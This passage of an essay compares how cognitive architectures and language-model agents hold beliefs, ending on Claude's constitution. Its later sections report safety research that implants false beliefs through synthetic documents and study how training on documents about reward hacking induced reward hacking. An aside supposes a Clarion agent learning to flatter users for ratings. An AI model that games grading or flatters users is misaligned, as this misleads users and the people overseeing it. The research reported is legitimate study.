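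The designers also build in defeaters, which can be harder to get right. In Pollock's example, someone fires a loaded gun at a man called Jones. By temporal persistence, the gun is still loaded when it fires, so Jones dies. But by the same schema, Jones is still alive, because he was alive a moment ago. The two conclusions deadlock, although Jones obviously dies. Pollock added an undercutter that blocks the assumption that something persists when the agent knows of a cause that would change it. In the run he printed, OSCAR first concluded that Jones was alive, then found the undercutter and withdrew the conclusion. It had received no new information in between, so its beliefs can change through further reasoning alone.

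The OSCAR Project's *MANUAL Chapter 7* allows designers to build in some knowledge, but says that an agent in a complex, changing world must gather the rest. Such an agent would normally have to learn the age of the Earth and whether geologists are reliable. None of the five schemas favors a scientific or religious worldview.

### Pollock's case against theories of belief revision

The AGM theory calculates an agent's new beliefs from its old beliefs and a new sentence. Pollock and Gillies object that this leaves out the arguments for those beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old only because of the geology page, and then learns that a student wrote the page as a hoax. The news doesn't contradict the belief, since the Earth could still be that old, so under AGM the agent adds the new sentence and keeps all its old beliefs. An OSCAR agent responds better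 by dropping the belief about the Earth's age, because the hoax undercuts the agent's only argument for it.

Pollock and Gillies also claim more broadly that abstract theories of belief revision are unnecessary, because one can apply a sufficiently detailed theory of justification to each case and see which beliefs change. They consider the theory behind OSCAR detailed enough for this.

The best reply is that abstract principles help to find mistakes in detailed theories. Prakken and Horty describe a witness, John, who says that he himself isn't credible. Under Pollock's 1987 rules, the agent would believe that John isn't credible, but would not accept the immediate consequence that his word is no reason to believe anything. This violates the principle, also required by AGM, that a rational agent should believe the logical consequences of its beliefs. Pollock's 1995 rules fixed this case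 but did not treat two witnesses who accuse each other the same way as three who accuse each other in a ring, and he revised the rules again in 2009. Anyone applying his theory has to choose a version, and general principles can help with that choice.

This reply supports abstract principles in general, but not the AGM principle that fails in the hoax example. *On the evolving relation between Belief Revision and Argumentation* (Falappa, García and colleagues, 2011) describes the two fields as complementary, which seems a better conclusion than Pollock and Gillies's.

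### OSCAR on the open web

Pollock called the architecture "the skeleton of an agent". Someone still has to supply sensors and many more reason schemas, and to encode every statement in formal logic. On 212 problems already in that form, taken from a standard library, OSCAR was on average 40 times faster than Otter, one of the most successful theorem provers in a competition of the time. To use web pages, OSCAR would need a translator to put them into formal logic. If the translator's output entered the graph as starting points, which always stand, OSCAR would have no way to defeat a mistranslation.

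The agent also needs to know a lot about how reliable its sources are. Its statistics about who is right on geology would have to come from other sources, which it would also have to assess. If it had learned mostly from the religious community's library and found it accurate on everyday matters, the same reason schemas could lead it to believe that the Earth is young.

Pollock wanted agents to be able to set aside a conclusion that seemed wrong even if they could find no fault in the argument, as mathematicians do with a suspicious proof. This might help an agent that reads a surprising claim on a web page. But he warned against giving agents too much control over their own thinking. An agent might decide to believe that it had achieved its goals, or avoid thinking about a problem with a theory it liked.

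An OSCAR agent has only one body of beliefs, even if it knows its sources well. The inference graph keeps Young Earth and its argument after they are defeated, so an engineer could write a program to collect everything that follows from the religious page. But OSCAR itself uses the graph to decide what to believe, not to answer from a worldview the agent rejects. In Pollock's earlier work, the agent could partly solve this by supposing that the Earth is about 6,000 years old, inferring that no fossil is older, and storing the result as an "if" statement. According to Prakken and Horty, he did not use this feature in his later work. Without stored contexts like GLAIR's, the agent would also have to suppose the community's other beliefs again for each new question.

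## Seven other designs: Clarion, Sigma, MBCA, H-CogAff, EM-ONE, CAMAL and SMCA

An OSCAR agent gets its beliefs by reasoning from what it perceives. People also learn a lot through practice, often without being able to say what they have learned. Someone who has ridden a bicycle for years may not be able to state a rule for staying upright. Clarion, an architecture by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, starts from this kind of knowledge and tries to turn some of it into explicit rules. It is one of the seven remaining designs that Sukhobokov and colleagues credit with a worldview module. Most of the seven aim at a human-like mind, which is a different goal from an accurate picture of the world.

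### Clarion: rules extracted from practice

Clarion has two levels. The bottom level consists of neural networks, which hold implicit knowledge. Their units generally mean nothing on their own, so an engineer can't find a belief there and read it. The top level holds explicit rules that link a condition to an action.

Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, describe how the agent gets from one level to the other. Suppose a delivery robot in situation x takes action a, receives reward r and ends up in situation y. The network has an estimate, Q(x, a), of the total reward to expect from taking a in x, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then does the following:

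1. It calculates r + γe(y) − Q(x, a), where e(y) is the highest estimate for any action in y and γ is the discount on later rewards. This is the gap between how good the action now looks and how good it looked before.
2. It adjusts the network slightly to reduce the gap.
3. If the quantity in step 1 is above a threshold, the action counts as a success. If no rule covers the case yet, the agent creates one: "in exactly this situation, do a".
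4. It keeps count of how often the rule succeeds and fails, and does the same for slightly wider and narrower versions. If the rule is doing well and a wider version looks better, the agent widens it. If it is doing badly and a narrower version looks better, the agent narrows it.

The agent compares two conditions by taking the difference between the logarithms of their adjusted success rates, each calculated as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). The adjustment keeps the agent from overrating a rule after one lucky attempt, since one success in one attempt gives 2/3 instead of 1.

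Suppose a robot's rule is "if the light is red and the road is wet, wait", and it has worked nine times out of ten. Its adjusted success rate is 10/12, or 0.83. Waiting in all circumstances has worked 15 times out of 40, an adjusted rate of 16/42, or 0.38. The rule is clearly better than always waiting, so the robot considers widening it. Waiting at a red light on wet or dry roads has worked 18 times out of 19, an adjusted rate of 19/21, or 0.90. The robot therefore drops the condition about the road.

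If the wider rule later fails too often, the agent can narrow it, or delete it if the narrowed rule could not match any possible situation. The agent also sets aside any narrower rules that a wide rule covers, and can bring them back if it narrows the wide rule. This is a modest version of how SNePS restores dropped hypotheses.

These rules specify what to do, which is not quite the same as what is true. For example, "Wait at red lights" doesn't describe lights or drivers. Reward is also the measure of a rule's success here, so the agent can't tell whether a rule works because it reflects the facts or for another reason. If users gave the agent better ratings for agreeing with them, it could extract the rule "when a member of the religious community asks how old the Earth is, answer 6,000 years".

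### The minefield and the sugar factory

Sun and colleagues compared Clarion with people at steering a simulated submarine. The task was to cross a field of 60 mines within 200 steps, using gauges for sonar, fuel, and the direction and distance of the target. In the standard condition, people practiced for 100 episodes a day over five days. Each experiment compared ten people with ten runs of the model.

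Some participants also had to explain their thinking while they watched replays, which improved their performance, but too much explanation worsened it. People who had to explain 15 of their 25 episodes succeeded only 10% of the time, or about 3% without one participant who reached 60%, compared with 33% for those who explained less. People also did worse when they listened for words from a certain category while steering. Clarion showed the same effects, and its learning curves correlated with the human ones at between 0.82 and 0.91 in the three conditions with reported correlations.

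The match is less impressive than those correlations suggest, because the researchers built in the idea that explanation encourages explicit rules. They lowered Clarion's threshold for learning rules to imitate people who were explaining themselves, and raised it to imitate people who were distracted. The results show that the idea could account for the human data, but Clarion did not predict the effects on its own.

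In *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, Slusarz and Sun (2001) gave Clarion explicit knowledge in advance. They simulated an earlier experiment in which people managed a sugar factory by choosing one of 12 workforce levels. Output followed the formula P = 2W − P₁ + noise, where W is the workforce and P₁ is the previous output. The experimenters told one group to choose the level halfway between the current output and the target. This rule works well because, if T is the target, it sets W = (P₁ + T)/2, and the formula then gives P = T + noise.

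The table shows the average number of on-target results in each block of ten trials. A result within one level of the target counted as on target.

| Group | People | Clarion |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.97 | 2.28 |
| Explained their thinking | 2.57 | 2.95 |
| Saw 12 correct examples | 4.63 | 4.09 |
| Received the halfway rule | 4.00 | 4.07 |

For the last group, Slusarz and Sun put the halfway rule in Clarion's top level. The score nearly doubled to four out of ten, which is still poor for an agent with such a good rule. One likely reason is that explicit rules had a weight of only 0.2, while the network had a weight of 0.8. A rule scores an action as either 0 or 1, so another action could win if the network scored it more than 0.25 higher than the rule's choice (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2).

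So an agent can store a correct rule, consult it at every step and still often do something else. Clarion passes the consultation test only in the sense that its rules influence its behavior. That is a good result for a model of people, who also scored 4.00 with the rule, but it would be less desirable in an agent meant to tell users the age of the Earth.

Other settings give explicit knowledge more power. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, describe a version in which negative conclusions at the top level can veto actions from the bottom level. In another version, the agent chooses a level at random, with a higher probability for whichever has been more successful. Designers can also supply fixed rules at the top level, which guide the network's learning at the bottom level.

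### Clarion's general knowledge

Clarion keeps general knowledge about the world in a separate subsystem, which comes closer to a worldview than its rules for action do. In *The Non-Action-Centered Subsystem*, Helie, Wilson and Sun describe the subsystem's top level as a network of concepts joined by explicit links, such as one from "dog" to "has four legs". The agent can learn links from outside sources or extract them from its own experience. The subsystem that chooses actions controls when the agent reasons with this knowledge and can retrieve the results.

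This part of Clarion passes the tests of storage, generality and consultation. But it is a general-purpose memory, and nothing in it organizes beliefs into a worldview or separates one worldview from another. Calling it a "worldview module" is therefore an overstatement, though less of one than for some of the other designs.

Clarion deals with exceptions by comparing strengths. Suppose Fido is a dog with three legs. Fido shares the features of dogs, so the agent infers by similarity that he has four legs, at slightly less than full strength. An explicit link from "Fido" to "has three legs" supports the correct conclusion at full strength. All the links fire together, so both conclusions become active. If the agent needs a single answer, it chooses at random, with better odds for the stronger conclusion. OSCAR would instead look for a reason to reject one of the conclusions.

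This method works for Fido because one conclusion is more specific than the other. The two pages about the Earth's age would be harder to handle. If the agent encoded each page as an explicit link of equal strength, both answers would be equally active, and it would give each about half the time.

Three reposts of the religious page would not change this directly, because a concept takes its strength from its strongest source. But the agent also stores past associations in an episodic memory and trains its neural networks on samples of them. Four copies could provide more training than one, so repetition might shape the agent's implicit associations without adding to the explicit belief.

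Clarion is also designed to reproduce errors in human reasoning. In one experiment, people learned that all flowers are susceptible to small insects called thrips, and judged how likely it was that all roses are. Roses are flowers, so the answer should be 1, but the average was 0.86. Clarion gave 0.87 because it mixed explicit rules with judgments of similarity. In a related problem, people's average increased to 0.99 when the experimenters stated that mosses are plants. Clarion matched this once the researchers doubled the weight of its explicit rules. An agent for the open web would always need that higher weight.

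### MBCA: starting knowledge and learned knowledge

The Meaningful-Based Cognitive Architecture (MBCA), by Howard Schneider, also combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. According to a passage Sukhobokov and colleagues quote, it is meant partly to help researchers form hypotheses about the mammalian cortex. It uses both knowledge its designer supplies at the start and knowledge it learns.

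An agent like this might start with "objects still exist when nobody can see them" and later learn "the bridge on Mill Lane is narrow". Both could meet the storage test, but only the first is general. Starting knowledge about how objects behave helps the agent predict events, so it is closer to a world model than a worldview. It would become part of a worldview if it also covered what matters and the agent's place in the world.

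The distinction affects how the agent should respond to contradictions. A learned belief can come with a record of the experience behind it, which a supplied belief may lack. If a page contradicts "the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old", the agent needs to know whether its designers meant that figure as a starting estimate or as something it should never give up, and the label "built in" doesn't specify which.

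### Sigma: beliefs as probability distributions

Paul Rosenbloom's Sigma combines symbols and neural networks differently. It represents almost everything with one structure, a factor graph, which breaks a complicated function into a product of simpler ones. For example, y² + yz + 2xy + 2xz equals (2x + y)(y + z). The first factor doesn't involve z and the second doesn't involve x. Suppose x and z can each take ten values. Summing the function directly over all of them for a given y would mean adding up 100 combinations. Sigma instead adds up the ten values of each factor and multiplies the two sums, by passing messages between the parts of the graph.

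*Controlling Synthetic Characters in Simulations* (Ustun, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) explains how designers use this. They define predicates, such as one that relates an object to its location, and conditionals, which connect predicates as rules or probabilities do. The agent then learns the numbers, such as a probability distribution over the places where an object could be. Each new experience shifts the distribution a little, through the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains neural networks.

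Sigma passes the tests of storage and consultation because an engineer can find and read the function for a predicate, and the agent's decisions depend on that function. Learned beliefs improved the agent's performance in one Sigma model, where it had to cross a grid of slippery ice with holes and each move could take it to any of three neighboring cells. The agent had difficulty with standard trial-and-error learning, but when it also learned where the holes were and where its moves led, it reached the goal about 79% of the time.

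Sigma is weaker on generality. A designer could define a predicate for the age of a planet, but *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018), a critique of several architectures, describes Sigma as not equipped at that time to take in a large store of general knowledge. Its designers would therefore have had to supply general beliefs piece by piece. Ustun and colleagues also list structure learning among the capabilities still under development. Until an agent has it, the designers decide which questions the agent can have beliefs about, and the agent learns only how probable each answer is.

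### Conflicting evidence in a factor graph

A factor graph combines evidence by multiplication. Suppose a designer built one for the Earth's age, with "old" and "young" equally likely at the start, and the geology page favored "old" by nine to one while the religious page favored "young" by four to one. The combined odds would be 9 to 4, so the agent would believe "old" with a probability of 0.69. This is close to the 0.67 that NARS reached by pooling evidence, but here the agent is uncertain which of two answers is right and does not treat the Earth as partly old.

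Copies distort the result more here than they do in NARS. If the designer treats three reposts of the religious page as independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds against "old" by four again. The odds of "old" fall to 9 to 256, a probability of 0.03.

The graph can also represent copying correctly if the designer adds a variable for what the original page says and makes the reposts depend only on that. Once the agent has read the original, it learns nothing new about the Earth from the reposts. This is a better solution than the NARS stamps, but somebody has to know that the pages are copies and draw the graph accordingly.

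Sigma has another mechanism that could be useful when sources disagree. It measures surprise by comparing a learned function before and after an update, so the more an observation changes the agent's beliefs, the more surprising it is. Ustun and colleagues used this in a model that searches a virtual environment for an item. The agent goes to the item if it is visible, and otherwise to whatever is most surprising. If nothing in view is new, it goes to one of the places it has observed least. It always found the item, although a purpose-built search method could have been much faster.

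An agent that read web pages could use surprise in a similar way. If a page sharply changed the agent's estimate of the Earth's age, the agent would look for more evidence. But surprise would not show which page was wrong, and the agent would give little attention to a false claim that fitted its existing beliefs.

### A shoplifter and a negotiation over fruit

Sigma's most relevant experiments are about other agents. Ustun and colleagues simulated a shop with two doors, an intruder who grabs an item and runs, and a guard who tries to get to the right door first. The intruder leaves either by the door it came in through or by the door nearest the item. The guard learns how valuable each movement would be to an intruder with each aim, then watches what the intruder does.

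Suppose the intruder takes a step worth 8 out of 10 to someone heading for the entrance, and 4 out of 10 to someone heading for the nearest door. That step favors the entrance by two to one. In the experiments, the guard identified the correct door very quickly and did not need to work out and compare the intruder's possible routes.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Theory of Mind in the Sigma Cognitive Architecture*, Pynadath, Rosenbloom and Marsella (2014) tested similar methods in a negotiation. Agents A and B take turns proposing how to divide two apples and two oranges. A wants as much fruit as possible. A cooperative B wants A to have everything, while a competitive B wants the apples for itself. B makes a suboptimal move 10% of the time.

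The researchers gave A four ways of learning about B. After 1,000 cycles, they switched B from cooperative to competitive, or the reverse, and continued for 250 more. The table shows A's average reward.

| What A learns about B | Time per cycle | Cooperative B | After B turns competitive | Competitive B | After B turns cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing explicit | 306 ms | 7.11 | 5.82 | 5.88 | 7.00 |
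| How B usually acts | 309 ms | 7.13 | 5.80 | 5.88 | 6.96 |
| Which of two known goals B has | 1,343 ms | 7.12 | 5.85 | 5.83 | 7.08 |
| B's goals, without a list | 560 ms | 7.17 | 5.82 | 5.85 | 6.99 |

When A had a list of B's two possible goals, it became more than 99.9% sure of the correct one, but this hardly improved its reward. It did less than 2% better than the others after each switch, and took more than four times as long per cycle as an agent with no model of B. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that B's behavior was too simple to bring out the differences. B didn't learn anything about A, so A could do well just by learning which offers worked.

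This is the paper that Sukhobokov and colleagues cite for Sigma, which probably explains why they credited Sigma with a worldview module. But A learns only what B wants and how B behaves, not what B thinks is true, and both agents can see the current offer, so B has little to be wrong about. The survey also lists PySigma, a newer version of Sigma, as a separate architecture, and does not credit it with a worldview. The term "worldview module" considerably overstates what either version has.

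### H-CogAff and EM-ONE: layers that monitor other layers

H-CogAff, by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, divides a human-like mind into three layers. The reactive layer responds directly to what is happening. The deliberative layer considers possibilities, such as what would happen if the agent took another route. The self-monitoring layer observes the agent's own thinking and can intervene in it.

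An agent built this way might at first give whichever age of the Earth came to mind most readily. Its deliberative layer could then compare the evidence on the two pages, and its self-monitoring layer could detect that it had given different answers on different days. This would be an improvement on David Lewis's fragmented beliefs about Nassau Street, which stayed in conflict until he happened to use them together. But the layers don't determine which answer the agent should keep.

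H-CogAff is a specification for a mind, not a finished program. Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed only implemented architectures and left out CogAff, the broader scheme to which H-CogAff belongs, as one of several "philosophical architectures". The three tests therefore apply only to what a future implementation of H-CogAff might do. Deliberation would require some stored beliefs that other processes use, but its division into layers doesn't require those beliefs to form a worldview.

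Push Singh's EM-ONE, from his 2005 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew on H-CogAff and, more heavily, on Marvin Minsky's theory of the mind as an "emotion machine". Singh wanted EM-ONE to support reflective common-sense thinking, and hoped the approach would eventually help explain feelings such as confusion and hope. He demonstrated it with two simulated robots that try to build a table together.

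EM-ONE stores much of its knowledge as narratives about what happens when agents act and interact. It also has procedures called critics, which detect problems and suggest what to do about them. Some critics deal with problems in the world, such as a table leg that won't stay attached. Others deal with faults in the agent's own reasoning, such as a plan that relied on a wrong assumption.

The narratives are stored beliefs that the critics consult. It is less clear whether they are general. A story about two robots and a table describes one episode, but an agent can apply it to other cases where two people need to lift something. This resembles Heylighen's view that stories can teach general rules. A library of stories about everyday cooperation still covers much less than a worldview does.

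A critic would be well suited to handling contradictory sources. It could detect that two pages give different ages for the Earth, then start a comparison of their evidence. But someone would have to write that critic and the knowledge it needs to judge the evidence. Detecting that a table leg has fallen off is easier, because the system can observe the error in its environment.

### The belief-desire-intention model

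CAMAL and SMCA both build on the belief-desire-intention model, which draws heavily on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. Intentions matter because an agent that constantly reconsidered every option would get little done.

A typical agent of this kind repeats a cycle:

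1. It receives an event, such as a sensor reading, a message or a new goal.
2. It updates its beliefs to reflect the event.
3. It looks for plans that fit the event and whose conditions hold according to its beliefs.
4. It commits to one of these plans, which becomes an intention.
5. It carries out the next step of an intention, then returns to step 1.

Suppose a delivery robot intends to cross the bridge on Mill Lane and receives a message that the bridge is closed. It adds this to its beliefs, finds a plan for detours and commits to another route. If the message is false, the robot makes a pointless detour, because the basic cycle doesn't require it to check the message.

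Step 2 is usually simple. In Jason, a well-known programming language for such agents, the standard procedure adds what the sensors now report and deletes earlier sensor beliefs that they no longer report. This works well for a traffic light, but if the program treated a web page's contents as a sensor reading, the agent would lose its belief about the Earth's age when it closed the page. Programmers avoid this by having the agent keep its own notes.

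Jason also labels beliefs with their sources, so an agent can store one age for the Earth from a geologist and another from a religious teacher. But the standard procedure does not make these beliefs consistent. If a plan looks up the Earth's age without specifying a source, the agent may use whichever stored answer it finds first. The programmer has to add any rules about which sources to trust.

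These agents easily pass the storage and consultation tests because their plans depend on an explicit set of beliefs. The model does not require beliefs about any particular subject, so a program could have thousands of beliefs about parcels and none about people. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that John Laird, who developed the architecture Soar, argued that toolkits for building such agents are not cognitive architectures, because an architecture must develop over time and use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks.

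### CAMAL and SMCA

Darryl Davis's CAMAL adds affect, a machine counterpart of emotion, to beliefs, desires and intentions. Affect can indicate how much something matters to the agent. In passages that Sukhobokov and colleagues quote, Davis writes that his group designed and implemented agents with motivational and emotive qualities. He also writes that design compromises can leave an agent with inherent conflicts, which it should be able to represent and reason about.

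Such conflicts can arise even when an agent has no doubts about the facts. A robot may want to deliver a parcel quickly and also save its battery, and affect can help it decide which goal deserves attention. But affect is a poor guide to factual questions such as the age of the Earth, because an answer can be comforting or alarming without being any more likely to be true. Pollock's warning about agents that choose to believe they have achieved their goals would apply strongly to an agent that let affect influence its beliefs as well as its priorities.

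SMCA, the Society of Mind Cognitive Architecture, takes its name from another of Minsky's ideas, that a mind consists of many simple agents that are not intelligent individually. The architecture comes from a 2008 doctoral thesis by Vijayakumar Maisuru Venkatamuni at the University of Hull. Its agents have different behaviors and work towards common goals in a simulated world. Metacognition, or thinking about thinking, helps set limits on what the group does.

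A society of agents makes it less obvious what the architecture as a whole believes. Suppose one agent stores the geologists' age for the Earth and another stores the religious community's. Each agent is consistent, so the principle of explosion doesn't let either one derive arbitrary conclusions. But if a user asks how old the Earth is, some component has to decide which agent replies. That component would do the same job as the "deeper layer" in Sukhobokov and colleagues' own proposal.

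"Belief component" would be a more accurate label than "worldview module" for both designs. Both use beliefs in a definite way to choose actions, but this doesn't require a connected picture of what exists and what matters.

### What another agent believes

The documented experiments with these designs fit Sukhobokov and colleagues' finding that the beliefs concern operational matters. Clarion learned about mines and sugar production, Sigma learned about a shop and a fruit negotiation, and EM-ONE reasoned about a table. Several of the designs also represent the agent's own thinking or other agents, which is their most useful feature for an agent that reads conflicting accounts.

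Gurney, Marsella and colleagues point out in *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* that people can't observe one another's minds, so they have to infer the beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions behind each action. A classic test of this ability uses a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and then Sally comes back. To predict where Sally will look for the marble, a child has to understand that Sally still believes it is in the basket, although the child knows it is in the box.

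Programs can do this too. *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind* describes a model, not one of the seven designs here, that observes other agents moving around simple grid worlds. It can infer that an agent has a false belief, and it passes a classic test of this ability.

The agent can use the same ability to answer one of the user's two questions about the Earth, "What does the religious community believe?" This is like asking where Sally will look. The agent can answer "about 6,000 years" without believing it, just as the child can answer "in the basket". With a good enough model of the community, the agent could also predict its answers to new questions, such as how it would explain a fossil.

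"How old is the Earth?" is a different kind of question, because the child in the test saw Anne move the marble, but the agent did not see the Earth form. The agent is like a child who hears two people disagree about where the marble is and can't look in the box. It could model both people's beliefs perfectly and still not know who is right.

Models of other people could help indirectly. The guard in Sigma's shop worked out what the intruder wanted from how it moved, and a similar method might help an agent work out whether a website is meant to inform or mislead. This would be evidence about how far to trust the site. But sincere people can be wrong, and the members of the religious community may well believe everything on their page.

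## Language-model agents: beliefs in trained weights, written principles and stored notes

The most capable agents of late 2026 are language-model agents, and by default they have no worldview module. Large language models are good at reporting what people believe, because they have learned from text by many people. It is harder to tell what a model itself believes, and where an engineer should look to find out.

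In a typical agent of this kind, an ordinary program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, stored notes and the user's task. The model continues the text, perhaps with a request for a web search. The program runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the task is done. None of these parts is designed to form or keep a general picture of the world. Developers train the model further to turn it into a usable assistant, but Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thinking Beyond Tokens* that this refines its behavior without changing the architecture.

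Elements of a worldview end up in three places anyway:

| Place | Who controls it | How to inspect it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The developer, by choosing the training data | Ask questions, or measure the model's internal activity | Train the model again |
| Written principles | Mainly the developer | Read them | Edit the text, then retrain if they work through training |
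| Stored notes | The agent, its user and whoever runs it | Read them | Edit or delete them |

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, a 2023 paper by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, describes these agents in terms taken from older research. Its framework has a working memory for the current task and three long-term memories: episodic memory for past events, semantic memory for knowledge about the world and the agent itself, and procedural memory for skills. A worldview fits most naturally in semantic memory, but that memory is optional. The framework classes the model's weights as procedural memory, which is a little awkward because they contain most of what the agent knows about the universe.

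Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, proposes something closer to a worldview module. His agents have a long-term memory of evolving knowledge about both the "World" outside the agent and the "Self", which is the agent's own hardware, software and knowledge. This is a reference framework, and he acknowledges a substantial gap between it and current systems.

### How training produces claims and leanings

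A language model starts by learning to predict text. Given "The Earth formed about 4.5 billion", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the next word in the text is "years", training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make "years" slightly more probable next time. After training on many pages about geology, the model reliably completes sentences about the Earth's age with the geologists' figure.

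It also learns from religious pages, where the best prediction is about 6,000 years. To predict both kinds of page well, it has to pick up clues about who is writing. A model at this stage therefore has something like GLAIR's contexts, but without labels or a list of assumptions, and nothing marks one context as the model's own view.

Later training mostly determines which figure the model gives. Developers reward answers that people or other models rate highly, so the model answers a plain question about the Earth's age with "about 4.5 billion years" nearly every time. It can still give the other figure when a user asks about the community.

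*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that when training data contains conflicting claims, models favor claims that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. Three reposts of the religious page could therefore count as extra evidence here too. Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training, but reworded copies are harder to catch.

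Training a model on one subject can also shift its views on others. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models that researchers trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift carried over to broader questions about worldview, but weakened as the questions got further from the training topics. It also affected a separate task that measured gender bias. So the beliefs in a model's weights are connected to some extent, as they should be in a worldview, even though no one specified the connections.

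### Implanting a false belief

Some safety researchers give models false beliefs, for example to see how a model behaves when it doesn't realize it is being tested. These experiments are also the best evidence on how firmly a model holds what it learned in training.

The main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues used it to convince a model that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F:

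1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true.
2. A language model turned the description into thousands of varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then criticized and revised them.
3. They trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

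Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims of varying plausibility, usually in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The easiest concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia's supposed withdrawal of its application to join the BRICS group. The hardest, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

They compared this method with two others. One put the claim in the prompt, using the best of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The other, AlphaEdit, changed the weights directly to replace one stored fact with another.

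A model that really believed the claim about cakes would use it without a reminder. The researchers asked models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks if they had learned them from documents or the prompt, though less often when the claims were blatantly false. Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim and leaving the rest of the model's beliefs unchanged.

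Prompted models and models trained on documents behaved differently when the researchers challenged the implanted claim. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models that had learned it from documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model.

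Longer reasoning also had little effect on the implanted beliefs. In tests with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the researchers varied the length of the reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). In one case, the model's reasoning included 350°F and described it as the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. So a developer can't count on reasoning to correct a false belief that an agent's training data supported. However, the training data here was unusually one-sided, with 40,000 documents in favor of one claim and no new documents against it.

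The blatantly false claims gave the oddest results. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is much like David Lewis's inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street, which guided him in different situations.

### A slot for beliefs in the prompt

Implanting beliefs this way requires a new round of training for each set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever they wrote in a labeled slot in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 subject areas, with 200 to 500 documents for each. During training, every document followed a prompt with that document's claim in the slot.

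They then put new claims in the slot and asked questions. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. These new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on claims from two public collections. When challenged, the model also abandoned the belief more easily than one implanted by separate training.

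The slot resembles a small worldview module. An engineer can read its contents and change them in seconds, and the model's answers usually change to match. But the model has no procedure for rejecting what is in the slot, so it accepts false claims as easily as true ones, much as the success postulate would require. The training also rewards the model for leaving out where a claim came from, which is the opposite of what SNePS does with origin sets. This would be a problem for an agent that had to compare sources.

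The experiment also shows that beliefs in the weights are hard to change one at a time. Models trained separately on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. The model with the slot kept most of that ability.

A model can also learn claims about itself from documents. In a preliminary study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed a tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to exploit flaws in how its work was graded. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behavior, but training on them could make models do it more or less often, so what a developer writes about a model can partly come true.

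### Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document on the values and character it wants Claude to have. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses.

Its principles therefore reach the model mainly through the weights. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at run time. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. The published version has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

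Anthropic wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to express no more or less confidence than the evidence supports, and to give balanced information on contested political questions. Claude may also answer within a framework it doesn't endorse, as long as the context makes this clear. These principles cover both of the user's questions about the Earth, and they are a short, plain-English version of the rules that Sukhobokov and colleagues' "deeper layer" would need.

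The constitution deals more directly with Claude's own place in the world. Askell and colleagues say they are uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status, and describe how they hope it will approach questions about its nature and identity. Fortune (2026) called this public stance unusual for a technology company and said it sets Anthropic apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

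Anthropic also has a practical reason to care about how Claude sees itself. Askell and colleagues think that training Claude on even a narrow behavior can change its self-image broadly. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions, even when this isn't in the user's interest. Claude might conclude from training on this rule that "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself", and act that way in other situations. They therefore generally prefer to explain their reasons and cultivate judgment, with a few firm prohibitions.

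The constitution is easy to read, but it describes what Anthropic intends. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behavior may not always match it. Editing the published text does not change a model that Anthropic has already trained.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

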